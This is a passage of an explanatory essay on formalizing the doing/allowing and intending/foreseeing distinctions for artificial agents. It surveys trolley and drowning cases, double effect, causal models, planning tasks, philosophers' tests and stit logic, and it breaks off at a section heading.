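# Formalizing doing versus allowing and intending versus foreseeing for artificial agents

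## The two distinctions and the models used to state them

Moral philosophers draw two distinctions about how a person is connected to a harm. The first is between doing harm, which means bringing it about, and allowing harm, which means failing to prevent a harm that has another source. The second is between intending a harm, as a goal or as a means to one, and foreseeing a harm that is neither but that the person knows will follow. People seem to rely on both distinctions in ordinary moral judgement, and either can change a verdict even when the number of people hurt stays the same.

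Computer scientists took an interest in these distinctions once software began choosing actions that affect people. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, wanted automated planners to take the ethics of their plans into account. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, expected that AI agents would need some way to evaluate moral responsibility. To do this, a program needs a test that takes a description of a situation and returns an answer, not just intuitions about cases. Most of the work is therefore in defining words like "bring about", "prevent" and "means" precisely.

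### Three cases

The runaway trolley comes from the British philosopher Philippa Foot. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one track and one man on the other. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) had the driver faint and gave the choice to a passer-by standing next to a switch. If the passer-by throws the switch, the trolley turns onto a side track and kills one workman. Otherwise it kills five. Thomson held that the passer-by may throw the switch in this case, which is called the switch case. Replacing the driver with a passer-by matters because a driver who fails to steer away kills five people by driving his trolley into them, while a passer-by who leaves the switch alone only lets them die.

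Thomson's footbridge case again has a trolley heading toward five people, but the agent is now on a bridge over the track, next to a very heavy man who is leaning over the railing. Only a heavy weight in the trolley's path will stop it, and the agent could shove the man onto the track. Everyone Thomson had asked about the case rejected shoving him.

In the drowning case, a stranger who cannot swim is in deep water, and a bystander who could pull him out does not. In the contrasting case, the bystander holds the stranger's head under.

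### The two doctrines

According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm. Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, illustrates it with a mountain rescue. A rescuer is rushing two badly injured men to hospital when she sees a third man, Charlie, in the path of a rolling boulder. It seems permissible to drive on, because the other two would die if she stopped. If the boulder instead blocks the road and she can get through only by pushing it onto Charlie, pushing it seems wrong, even though this would also save two lives at the expense of one. Woollard thinks that if we gave up the doctrine, we would have to revise morality radically, either by permitting people to kill to protect their own projects or by requiring them to make constant sacrifices to save strangers.

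The doctrine does not settle the switch case by itself. Throwing the switch kills one and leaving it lets five die, so if killing one were always worse than letting five die, the passer-by would have to stand back. Thomson took the case to refute that general claim. But the distinction may still carry weight here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports a reply by Frances Kamm, who puts five people on each track. If killing and letting die were on a par, it would not matter whether the passer-by turned the trolley, and yet it seems clear that she must not. (Thomson herself decided in 2008 that turning the trolley was wrong even in the original case, so the verdict on the switch is not a fixed data point.)

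The doctrine of double effect concerns intention. A harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect when the same harm would be impermissible as an end or a means. The idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas's defence of killing in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the four traditional conditions, which come from Catholic moral theology. In paraphrase:

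1. The act itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent does not will the bad effect, and would get the good effect without it if that were possible.
3. The good effect flows from the act at least as directly as the bad effect does, so that the bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is weighty enough to compensate for the bad one.

The switch case meets all four conditions. Moving a switch is morally neutral in itself, the passer-by wants the five to live, the five are safe as soon as the trolley leaves their track, whether or not anyone is on the other one, and five lives outweigh one. The footbridge case fails the third condition because the heavy man's body stops the trolley. Someone who thinks shoving people is bad in itself will say it also fails the first.

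Merely foreseeing a harm does not excuse it. Foot compares merchants who knowingly sell poisonous cooking oil with gravediggers who hand out the same oil to get more business. Only the gravediggers intend the deaths, but both groups are murderers. The merchants fail the fourth condition because earning a living cannot justify the deaths, whether intended or merely foreseen. In the traditional Catholic version, the ban on killing an innocent person as a means is absolute. Secular versions usually just require a stronger justification when the harm is a means.

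The two distinctions cross, and all four combinations occur.

| | Harm intended | Harm merely foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm done** | Shoving the man off the footbridge | Throwing the switch |
| **Harm allowed** | Leaving a child to drown in order to inherit | Driving past Charlie to save two others |

Foot argued in 1967 against treating "what we do" and "what we directly intend" as the same thing. In her example, a hospital could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. The sixth patient's death would be a side effect, yet making the gas seems wrong. Foot concluded that the difference between injuring and failing to aid explains more than intention does.

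The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a contrasting case in *Intention and Permissibility*, a symposium with Jonathan Dancy. A driver could restart a stalled car carrying medicine to a dying patient, but he holds back so that the patient's organs will become available to five others. He only allows the death, but his refusal looks far worse than choosing to help a different car that is carrying medicine to five people. A program with only one of the distinctions would probably get one of these two cases wrong.

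### Permissibility, blame and the ranking of outcomes

Both doctrines concern whether an act is permissible. Arguments about these cases often confuse that question with what the act reveals about the agent or how much blame the agent deserves. James Rachels described two men who each set out to drown a young cousin in the bath. Smith drowns the boy. Jones finds him already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels inferred that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn answered that the doctrine of doing and allowing is about how much it takes to justify an act, and that two unjustified acts can be equally bad. In his example, the police need less justification than a private citizen to enter a home, but an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse.

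Scanlon argues against double effect itself by separating whether an act is permissible from how the agent decided on it. In his example, a commander proposes to bomb a munitions plant, which will kill civilians nearby and probably also weaken support for the war. A prime minister asked whether the raid is permissible would hardly reply that it depends on the commander's intention. On Scanlon's view, what the raid would achieve and whom it would kill determine whether it is permissible, while intention matters when someone later assesses how the agent decided. If he is right, a test of intention belongs in an audit of a machine's decisions rather than in the filter that its plans must pass.

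Foot gives one practical reason to consider an agent's intentions before it acts. If the workman on the side track found a foothold and survived, the tram driver would not climb down and kill him with a crowbar, whereas a judge who needs an innocent man dead to calm a riot would have to try again if his victim survived. Foot did not accept this as a defence of the doctrine of double effect, because it relies on a difference in how certain the death is. But the difference matters considerably when predicting what an agent will do next.

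A rule that looks only at outcomes and picks the best one must treat pulling the switch and pushing someone off the footbridge alike, because both cases offer the same two outcomes: one dead and five alive, or five dead and one alive. Lindner and colleagues give each survivor a value of 1 and each death a value of −1. In both cases, acting then scores 5 − 1 = 4 and doing nothing scores 1 − 5 = −4, so their utilitarian rule permits the push and forbids doing nothing.

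Uncertainty does not change this. The usual extension is expected utility, which multiplies the utility *u* of each possible outcome *o* by its probability given the act *a*, and adds up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · *u*(*o*)

If the workman has an even chance of finding a foothold, throwing the switch scores 5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 5. If the heavy man has an even chance of surviving while still stopping the trolley, shoving him also scores 5.

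A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results alone, may reply that the two acts are alike and the intuition is wrong. Someone who wants to keep the intuition could add to the list of outcomes, so that "a death used as a means" counts as worse than "a death". The calculation then matches the intuition, but someone must first sort the deaths into the two kinds, and there is still no test for doing so.

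### Causal models

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that describe how they depend on one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, such a model determines what would have happened in other circumstances and predicts the effects of interventions. Factors outside the model set the values of its exogenous variables, and the equations set the values of the rest, which are called endogenous. If the dependencies among variables contain no loops, each setting of the exogenous variables yields exactly one solution.

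For the switch, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use three endogenous variables. *A* is 1 if the agent pulls the lever and 0 if not. *O*₁ is 1 if the five die, and *O*₂ is 1 if the one dies. An exogenous variable settles *A*, and the other two equations are

*O*₁ = 1 − *A*  *O*₂ = *A*

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves all the other equations unchanged. This gives a precise meaning to the but-for test, under which one event causes another if the second would not have occurred but for the first. Halpern (2015) notes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that this is the standard test of causation in law. If the agent pulled the lever, then *A* = 1 and *O*₂ = 1. Setting *A* to 0 changes *O*₂ to 0, so the pull caused the one death. If the agent left the lever alone, then *A* = 0 and *O*₁ = 1. Setting *A* to 1 changes *O*₁ to 0,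 so by the same test, leaving the lever alone caused the five deaths.

The but-for test does not separate killing from letting die, and changing the test alone would not fix this. In the drowning case, let *R* be 1 if the bystander rescues the stranger, so that the death is *D* = 1 − *R*. If instead the bystander can hold the stranger under, let *P* be 1 if he does, so that *D* = *P*. Substituting *P* for 1 − *R* makes the two equations identical. Distinguishing the two bystanders therefore requires additional information, such as which value of each variable is the default.

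The but-for test also misses some obvious causes. In a standard example, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle while Billy waits, ready to throw if she does not. The bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw, so the test does not count her throw as a cause. Refined tests of actual causation do count it, because they hold fixed the fact that Billy never threw.

Interventions can also distinguish means from side effects. In the switch model, holding *A* at 1 and forcing *O*₂ to 0, as if the trolley had missed the workman, leaves *O*₁ at 0. The five still live, so the death is a side effect. Thomson had proposed an informal version of this check, based on whether the plan would still work if the one person vanished just beforehand. She found it too simple, because it rules out turning the trolley when the side track loops back towards the five, which she thought permissible.

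In the footbridge case, the classification depends on which variables the modeller includes. If one variable represents the man's body blocking the track, forcing it to 0 kills the five, so the blocking is a means. Without that variable, the equations are the same as those for the switch, and the man's death is a side effect. Even with the variable, forcing only his death to 0 leaves the five alive, so strictly the plan depends on his body blocking the track and not on his death. Foot mocked this kind of defence by imagining trapped cave explorers who say they only wanted to blow the fat man blocking the exit into small pieces, but she admitted that it is hard to say where the line between intended and foreseen harm falls.

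### Planning tasks

A planning task consists of state variables, an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. A state gives every variable a value. An action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can take the action, and effects, which change the values of variables. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal holds.

Lindner and colleagues model the switch case with four variables: *man*, *men*, *tram* and *lever*. At the start everyone is alive, the tram is at its starting point and the lever points right, towards the five. The agent can do nothing or take its one action, *pull*, which flips the lever. The tram moves by itself at two fixed times, first onto the track the lever selects and then into whoever is there, killing them. The goal is *men = alive*. If the agent pulls at the start, the tram goes left and kills the man,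 and the goal is reached. If it never pulls, the tram goes right and kills the five, so the goal fails.

In Lindner and colleagues' footbridge task, the only action is *push*, which changes *man* from *onBridge* to *deadOnTrack*. The tram kills the five if the man is still on the bridge. To test whether a harm is a means, they delete it from the plan and check whether the goal still holds. The five on the main track survive even without *man = dead*, but the five below the bridge die without *deadOnTrack*, so only the second harm is a means. Their version of double effect therefore permits pulling the lever and forbids pushing the man. Two modelling choices contribute to the ban on pushing. The model gives *push* a negative value of its own, so pushing fails the first condition by stipulation. It also uses the single value *deadOnTrack* for both the man's death and his blocking the track,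 so the explorers' excuse cannot arise.

### What a formal account has to supply

An account of the two doctrines needs a test of the agent's causal role, a baseline, and a test of the agent's reasons, whichever kind of model it uses. The causal test must distinguish killing one person by pulling the lever from letting five die by not pulling it, which the but-for test does not do.

The baseline is the course of events against which the account measures the agent's contribution. When a bystander doesn't rescue a drowning stranger, the stranger loses his life through the bystander's choice if the baseline is a rescue, but loses nothing if the baseline is a world in which the bystander took another path home. Definitions of harm for AI systems also require someone to choose a point of comparison. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares the utility of what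 actually happened with a default utility, while *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the expected harm of a decision relative to a chosen baseline decision.

The test of reasons needs information about the agent's goals. A planning task includes a goal but a causal model does not, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add probabilities and a utility function and assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. Roughly, an agent then intends an outcome if he would not have acted had the act not affected that outcome. The passer-by would throw the switch even if it did not affect whether the workman died, so he does not intend the death. Trained AI systems often have no explicit goal or utility function, so *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a definition of intention that an observer can test from behaviour.

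## Philosophers' tests for doing and allowing

The equations for the two bystanders in the drowning case have the same form, so any test that distinguishes them must use something the equations leave out. Some philosophers look for it by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had been absent or had moved differently. Others ask whether the agent's behaviour was part of the process that led to the harm.

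### Taking the agent away

The simplest test is to remove the agent and see whether the harm still occurs. Alan Donagan proposed a version in 1977. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagined that the agent had not interfered at the relevant moment, perhaps because the agent was asleep or in a trance. If the harm would have come about anyway, the agent allowed it; otherwise, the agent did it.

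An unconscious bystander would neither hold the stranger under (*P*) nor rescue him (*R*), so removing agency means setting *P* to 0 in one equation and *R* to 0 in the other. With *P* at 0 the stranger lives, so holding him under was doing harm. With *R* at 0 he still drowns, so failing to rescue him was allowing harm. The test works here because it adds the missing fact, the value each variable takes when nobody exercises any agency.

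Jonathan Bennett objected to Donagan's test with the example of Henry, whose hand is about to jerk in a spasm he can barely control. The spasm would press a button and set off an alarm, but Henry holds it back. If Henry had been in a trance, he would have set the alarm off, so by Donagan's test he made the alarm stay silent. Most of us would say he merely refrained from setting it off.

In 1989 Shelly Kagan discussed a more drastic test, which counts an agent as doing harm if the victim would have been better off had the agent never existed. He then described a king's youngest son who squanders his inheritance, begs food from his elder brother, the new king, and starves when the brother refuses. Without the elder brother, the younger one would have inherited the throne, so the test counts a refusal of help as a killing. Woollard points out that Donagan's version gets this case right, because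 an unconscious king would not have fed his brother either. Kagan's wording also fails because it compares the victim's overall welfare. A king who stabs his queen in the thigh while saving her from choking has harmed her, but she is still better off than if he had never existed. In *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (2008), Woollard concludes that a test must follow one particular harm, in this case the wound.

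Kagan also tried asking what would have happened without the agent's particular reaction to the situation. This is the but-for test again, and it does not separate doing from allowing, because the drowning woman would not have drowned if the agent had not refused to save her. Kagan used these failures to cast doubt on the distinction.

Backup killers are a problem for all the tests that remove the agent. In a case by Frances Howard-Snyder, the assassin Sassan shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, stands ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. If Sassan were absent or in a trance, Victor would still die. The tests therefore imply that Sassan merely let Victor die, although Sassan's bullet killed him.

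Woollard thinks the tests wrongly assume that whoever does or allows a harm makes the difference to whether it happens. Suppose Sassan shoots Victor dead while Baxter stands ready to kill Victor if Sassan does not. If Baxter were behind a bullet-proof shield, Sassan could not have saved Victor, but he would still have killed him by shooting. Woollard therefore applies the test to a fact about the agent's behaviour instead of to the harm. If Sassan had never existed, it would not be true that he pulled the trigger, so pulling the trigger is an action. It would still be true that he did not shoot Baxter, so not shooting Baxter is an inaction. This seems right, but someone must first identify which fact about Sassan led to the death. To do that, a program would need a test of actual cause that counts Suzy's throw as the cause even though Billy stood ready to throw.

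It would also need a setting that represents the agent's absence. The king example shows that "never existed" and "unconscious" are different settings with different results, and a causal model contains neither unless the modeller adds it.

### Measuring the ways the agent could have moved

Bennett wanted to distinguish doing from allowing without relying on a moral judgement. He noted that whether someone "killed" a houseplant by not watering it depends largely on whether watering it was their job. In *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett (1980) therefore replaced the contrast between killing and letting die with one between what happens because someone did something and what happens because they did not.

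Bennett explained his distinction with a vehicle on a slope above a cliff. In one story, John pushes the vehicle and starts it rolling. In another, it is already rolling towards a rock that would stop it, and John kicks the rock away. In a third, the rock lies beside the path and John does not put it in the way. Bennett classes the kick with the push, although most people would say that John "lets" the vehicle go over by kicking the rock away.

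The word "not" cannot mark the line between doing and allowing. In a later article, *Positive and Negative Relevance*, Bennett (1983) imagined a sceptic who invents a verb, "to ose", meaning not to close a gate. The sceptic can then say that an accident happened because the keeper osed the gate. Bennett answered by considering all the ways the agent could have moved at the time. The harm happened because of what the agent did if most of those ways would have avoided it, and because of what he did not do if most would have led to it.

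Suppose, with invented numbers, that John's possible movements divide into 1,000 equally specific kinds. When the rock is in the vehicle's way, kicking it away is one of 20 kinds that would dislodge it and destroy the vehicle, and the other 980 would spare the vehicle. When the rock lies beside the path, perhaps 20 kinds would put it in the way and save the vehicle, and the vehicle would be destroyed if he made any of the other 980. The drowning cases have the same pattern, since few movements would hold a man's head under water and few would pull him out.

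The hard part is defining "equally specific". Counting individual movements doesn't work, because there are infinitely many on each side of any useful dividing line. Bennett relied instead on objective measures of space and time. The claims that an object is drifting north-east at 5 miles per hour and that it is drifting south-west at 7, with the same margins of error, are equally specific, so they get equal areas. He admitted that this does not work for everything. For example, nobody can say whether "shocking pink" is as specific as "royal blue".

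A measure of this sort might exist for a robot arm, since its movements are changes of position over time. A planning task has only a list of named actions, so the test depends on how the modeller wrote the list. In the planning version of the switch case, the agent can do nothing or pull the lever, so exactly half of its options kill the workman and the test has no clear answer. If the modeller replaces *pull* with three actions, for the left hand, the right hand and both hands, three of the four options kill him and the test classes the death as something the agent allowed. A system that acts by writing text probably has the same problem as the colours.

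In another case, Henry is in a sealed room with metallic dust in the air. If he stays perfectly still, the dust will settle, close a tiny circuit and set off an explosion. If he moves at all, nothing will happen. Keeping still is only one of an enormous number of options, so by Bennett's test the explosion would be something Henry did. Warren Quinn added a victim, Bill, and a mirror-image case in which any movement sets off a motion detector and kills Bill. By the same test, Henry would only be allowing Bill's death if he waved an arm. Quinn thought that Henry may stay still in the first room if that is the only way to save five other people, but may not move in the second room for the same purpose.

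Bennett accepted the verdict about the dust. He thought people assume that a motionless agent is only allowing because it takes work to set up a situation where staying still is almost the only way to produce a result. He supported this with the case of an agent who finds himself sitting on someone's chest, where she will suffocate if he stays still. Staying still does look like doing harm in that case. But the chest case doesn't help with the motion detector, where it seems at least as clear that waving an arm kills Bill.

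The backup killer is a problem for this test too, because most of the ways Sassan could have moved would have left Victor dead. Bennett replied that Victor would then have died slightly later, and that the test should be applied to his death at the exact time it happened. Howard-Snyder then changed the story so that Baxter's shot would land at the same moment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Woollard repairs the test in a 2015 book by asking whether the relevant fact about Sassan's behaviour, that he pulled the trigger, would still have been true if he had moved in most of the other ways open to him. It would not, so he did the harm.

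### Following the harmful sequence

In her later papers, Foot asked how the agent was related to the sequence of events that ended in the harm, and she distinguished four relations. Initiating a sequence and sustaining one that would otherwise have stopped are ways of doing harm. Forbearing to prevent a sequence and enabling it by removing an obstacle are ways of allowing harm. The bystander who holds the stranger under initiates the fatal sequence, and the one who walks past forbears to prevent it. John's kick at the rock counts as enabling, so Foot classifies it as allowing harm, whereas Bennett classifies it as doing harm.

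Foot's test handles the backup killer case. Woollard notes that two sequences could have killed Victor, and that Sassan started the one that did by pulling the trigger.

Quinn's counterexample was a man who always fires up his aged neighbour's furnace before the fuel runs out. One day he rushes off to save five friends, and the neighbour freezes to death. This is clearly allowing, yet Quinn saw no deadly sequence under way before the man left. Samuel Rickless answered that the worsening weather, the neighbour's frailty and his inability to light the furnace made up such a sequence. Woollard adds that the test should be whether the sequence is independent of the agent, whatever the order of events. A driver who passes Charlie an hour before the boulder starts to roll allows his death just as much as one who passes while it is rolling.

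Woollard takes "independent" to mean that the agent's behaviour is not part of the sequence leading to the harm. It cannot mean that the harm would have happened whatever the agent did, because then the agent would not even have allowed it. Woollard concedes that Foot never explained what makes something part of the sequence rather than a background condition. Theories of causation give limited help, because on two of the three main approaches, which condition counts as "the cause" depends on what the person asking finds interesting.

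A program that traces energy or momentum from the agent to the victim would detect a push but miss most shootings. Jonathan Schaffer pointed out that in many guns the trigger only disconnects a catch, called the sear, that holds back a spring. The gunman removes an obstacle, and the energy comes from elsewhere. Even a stab to the heart kills through an absence, the lack of blood to the brain. Such a program therefore needs a rule about which absences can be part of the causal process.

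### Action, inaction and intended inaction

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended a test closer to the plain contrast between acting and not acting. The test is whether the agent's most direct contribution to the harm is an action. One contribution is more direct than another if the other matters only because it explains the first. In the mountain rescue, the rescuer acts when she drives two men to hospital, but her driving contributes to Charlie's death only by explaining why she did not free him. Her most direct contribution is the failure to free him, so she allows his death. When she pushes the boulder onto him, the push is her most direct contribution, so she does the harm.

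Sassan's most direct contribution is pulling the trigger, whether or not Baxter is across the street. If Sassan had sat making a daisy chain while Baxter fired, his contribution would have been an inaction.

Quinn added a clause that counts some intended inactions as doing. Suppose you are on a train, on your way to save some people from drowning, when you see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want to reach the people who are drowning. Quinn held that you kill the person on the track, because the train is then acting as your agent. If you had left it running for some other reason, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, you would only have allowed the death. A program that applies this clause therefore needs the agent's reason for holding back before it can classify the inaction as doing or allowing. The clause would presumably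 also apply to someone who leaves a machine running because he wants what it is doing.

Bennett objected that Quinn never explained what makes something an action, why failing to help isn't one, or why pushing a boulder isn't just a failure to leave it alone. A planning task avoids the question by listing the actions in advance, but the list can treat similar-looking cases differently. For example, one ventilator might stop when the software sends an "off" command, while another stops unless the software sends a "continue" signal every minute. If the software stops the patient's air, its most direct contribution is an action with the first machine (sending "off") and an inaction with the second (not sending "continue").

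### Removing a barrier, and whose barrier it is

Switching off a ventilator is a problem case for Foot and Quinn as well. On the usual reading of Foot, everyone who does it merely enables a death, and so allows it. On Quinn's test, everyone who does it does harm, apart from exceptions that he mentioned but never spelled out. Jeff McMahan argued that both uniform answers are wrong. In his view, a patient's enemy who sneaks into the hospital and turns off the ventilator kills the patient, while a doctor who turns it off with official sanction lets the patient die, even if both make the same hand movement.

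In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan looks for the factual criteria behind such judgements. He argues that removing a barrier counts as allowing harm only if the remover provided the barrier and it either needs more from him to keep working or has not yet begun to work. Otherwise the remover does harm. Suppose your accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to sign away a tenth of your income to save a starving village, and you phone to stop him. You allow the deaths, because you provided the money and it has not yet reached anyone. But if a firefighter sets up a self-standing net under a man who has jumped from a burning building, and the man's enemy drags it away, the enemy kills him, because he did not provide the net.

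The enemy's malice may distort our judgement of these pairs, so Woollard keeps the motive fixed. A man needs a net to save his wife Violet, who is trapped in another burning building. Woollard holds that he allows a stranger's death if he takes back his own net from under the stranger, but does the harm if he takes the stranger's net. Rickless holds that all such removals count as allowing harm once we set the malice aside. Others, including Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, put them in a separate category, harder to justify than allowing harm and easier to justify than doing it.

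McMahan counts aid as still needing something from its provider if it uses resources that properly belong to the provider, even when the provider has nothing left to do. In *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, Persson and Savulescu (2005) raise a serious objection to this rule. They argue that resources properly belong to someone when he may rightfully use them, so the rule relies on a judgement about what is permissible, and it is circular to then use the distinction to explain why the doctor may switch off the machine. Under their own test, you let something happen if it would also have happened had you made no decision at all. By that test the doctor kills the patient, and a mother who does not feed her baby lets it die. They accept both results because they do not think that killing is in itself harder to justify than letting die.

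Woollard thinks that facts about ownership belong in the test. Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, describes Bob, who needs to reach hospital after a snake bite, and Victor, who is trapped in the path of a boulder. A parked car would stop the boulder, and Bob drives it away. If the car is Bob's, he allows Victor's death. If it is Victor's, he does the harm. Her account rests on "substantial" facts, which are suited to be links in a harmful sequence. Positive facts, such as a boulder rolling, are substantial. Negative facts, such as the absence of a wall, are normally background conditions. As a procedure, it runs roughly as follows:

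1. Find the fact about the agent's behaviour on which the harm depends. If it is a negative fact, such as not moving the car into the boulder's path, the agent normally allowed the harm.
2. If it is a positive fact, check whether it matters only because it removed a barrier. Suppose the boulder had been too big for the car to stop. If driving the car away would then have made no difference, it mattered only through the car's absence.
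3. If so, ask whose barrier it was. The absence of the victim's own barrier counts as a link in the sequence, so removing it is doing harm. The absence of the agent's barrier does not, so removing it is allowing harm.

Guns required an amendment to these steps, because the sear belongs to the gunman and he would otherwise count as merely withdrawing his own barrier. Woollard answers that the sear helps to create the pressure that fires the bullet, and that an agent's resource counts as a link when it is part of the harmful sequence.

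The tests disagree as follows about Sassan and the two people at the ventilator.

| Test | Sassan shoots while Baxter waits | Doctor switches off the ventilator | Intruder switches it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the harm have happened had the agent been unconscious? | Allowing | Doing | Doing |
| Would most possible movements have led to it? | Allowing | Doing | Doing |
| Did the agent start or sustain the sequence? (usual reading) | Doing | Allowing | Allowing |
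| Was the most direct contribution an action? | Doing | Doing | Doing |
| Did the remover provide the barrier? | Does not apply | Allowing | Doing |
| Do substantial facts link the agent to the harm? | Doing | Allowing, if the doctor acts for the owner | Doing |

A program can reach the answers in the bottom two rows only if it has a record of who is entitled to what. A record of legal ownership is not enough, because in Woollard's sense a rented car belongs to the person renting it, and a third party's net belongs to the victim if its owner meant the victim to use it. Two people who disagree about who is entitled to a ventilator will also disagree about whether switching it off is a killing.

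Woollard's 2015 book, *Doing and Allowing Harm*, added that a negative fact can be a link if it runs against our normal presuppositions. For example, an actor's failure to turn up can be a link to a spoiled performance, because we take it for granted that actors turn up. Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, imagines a war zone where bombs that suck the oxygen out of the air have become common. The absence of oxygen is no longer surprising there, so by this rule a person who sets off such a bomb merely allows the victims to suffocate. This classification is plainly wrong, and a system that learned what is normal from data could make the same mistake. Colombo (2018), in *The Doing/Allowing Distinction*, prefers Christopher Hitchcock's self-contained causal networks, which also depend on expectations, and accepts that some cases may have no correct classification.

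### Whether the distinction matters morally

Bennett thought his analysis showed that the distinction has no moral weight. If someone's conduct leads to a disaster, he argued, they are no less to blame just because most of the alternatives would have led to it too. He extended this to killing and letting die, arguing that letting someone die is negative relevance to a death plus features such as knowledge, which if anything add to the blame. In his view, killing differs from other positive relevance to a death only in features such as not using a hired killer, and nobody thinks that hiring a killer is an excuse.

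Bennett also explained why people believe otherwise. An order to do a particular thing rules out most of the ways you could move, so obeying it will often be burdensome, while an order not to do something leaves you nearly all of them. He compared this to the difference between being banished to Liechtenstein and being banished from it. People also tend to know less about what they allow than about what they do. Bennett notes that when a woman dies in a fire, almost anyone could have saved her by phoning at midnight to wake her, but none of us had any reason to call. When burden and knowledge are equal, he thought the distinction made no moral difference.

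Kagan raised a different doubt, arguing that no analysis could both match our intuitions about cases and pick out something that matters morally. The tests above give his view some support. Each test that avoids moral terms misclassifies Sassan, the doctor or the intruder, and only Woollard's, which relies on entitlement, classifies all three correctly.

Quinn defended the doctrine of doing and allowing by arguing that your body is yours only if you have a say over what others do to it. If others may kill you whenever they stand to gain more than you lose, your say is never decisive, and your body in effect belongs to the community. A right not to be harmed without your consent gives you that say. Howard-Snyder replied that this does not show why the protection should follow the line between doing and allowing, rather than, for example, giving special protection to the upper half of the body.

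Woollard tries to fill this gap with the idea of imposition. When someone does harm, an unbroken chain of substantial facts runs from their behaviour into something that belongs to the victim. When morality requires someone to prevent a harm, another person's needs take over the use of their body or goods. For anything to be properly yours, you need protection against both kinds of imposition, and the doctrine provides it by forbidding people to do harm but often permitting them to allow it. A rule that treated doing and allowing alike would have to forbid others to let harm come to your body, which would give you authority over their bodies.

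She also uses this to answer Bennett, arguing that it does matter what share of your possible movements a requirement leaves open, because a demand to make one specific thing true of your body puts your body at someone else's disposal. Her conclusion is that if anything belongs to us, some version of the doctrine holds. A critic who rejects the doctrine must then deny that even our own bodies belong to us, which is hard to accept, though Bennett might accept it.

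The doctrine could hold in general and still fail in particular cases. Persson and Savulescu describe a dying patient whose body has adapted to a drug that turns out not to prolong his life. If the doctors stop the drug, he will die of shock just when he would otherwise have slipped into a final coma. Stopping the drug is killing, because it creates a new cause of death, but forbidding it would be unreasonable. Kamm's account can accommodate this case. She holds that letting die is often easier to justify because the victim loses only life that he would have had through the agent's help, and that a killing with the same features is morally on a par with letting die. McMahan had a broader doubt. He found it hard to believe that, in a choice between killing one person and letting two die, how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than a whole life.

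An agent that applied the doctrine strictly might also do almost nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that almost anything we do will cause some unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, it seems we should be as passive as possible. Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify only where the behaviour raises someone's risk of harm in advance. A program could apply her restriction if it had probabilities of harm for each person affected.

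Not all of the defences apply to machines. Kamm points out that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can, so a reason for the constraint based on the victim's status applies to both. A reason based on the agent's point of view may not apply to a machine without experiences. Woollard argues that the permission to allow harm protects the agent's claim to its own body and goods, but it is unclear what the permission would protect in a machine's case, apart from its owner's property. In 2023 she argued that how the distinction applies to the people who design and use machines depends partly on norms and conventions that do not exist yet.

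## Logics of agency: bringing about, letting happen and refraining

Philosophical logicians approach agency by asking which outcomes each of an agent's options guarantees. They use an operator, "sees to it that" (stit), which turns any sentence into a sentence about agency, so "The gate is shut" becomes "Ann sees to it that the gate is shut". In *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, Belnap (1991) traces the idea back to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed doing as making something so or making it not so.

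### Moments, histories and choices

Belnap models time as a tree of moments, each with one past and possibly many futures. A history is one complete path through the tree. At every moment, each agent has one or more possible choices, and each choice is the set of histories that could still happen if the agent made it. An agent's choices at a moment partition the histories through that moment, so each history belongs to exactly one choice. An agent usually can't pick out a single history, because what happens also depends on chance and other agents.

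Belnap adds two limits on choice. An agent cannot choose now between histories that separate only later. When several agents choose at the same moment, every combination of their choices must leave at least one history open, so no agent's choice can rule out another's.

Belnap and Michael Perloff began with an operator that looks back from an outcome to the earlier choice that guaranteed it. The "deliberative" operator, which von Kutschera and Horty proposed, is simpler because it applies at the moment of choice. At a moment *w* on a history *h*, agent *i* deliberatively sees to it that φ if:

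- φ is true on every history in the choice that *i* makes at *w*, and
- φ is false on at least one history through *w*, so that it was not already inevitable.

Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard give the symbols in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007):

*w/h* ⊨ [*i* dstit: φ]  iff  *w/h′* ⊨ φ for all *h′* ∈ Choiceᵢʷ(*h*), and *w/h″* ⊨ ¬φ for some *h″* ∈ *H*_w

Here *H*_w is the set of all histories through *w*, and Choiceᵢʷ(*h*) is the choice of *i*'s that contains *h*. The sentence φ is usually about the future, for example "the stranger will drown".

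The requirement that φ was not inevitable rules out some silly results. Someone who bandages an injured man sees to it that an injured man is bandaged, but doesn't see to it that there is an injured man. A sleeping agent has only one choice, which contains every history, so no φ can meet both conditions, and the agent sees to nothing.

### The drowning case

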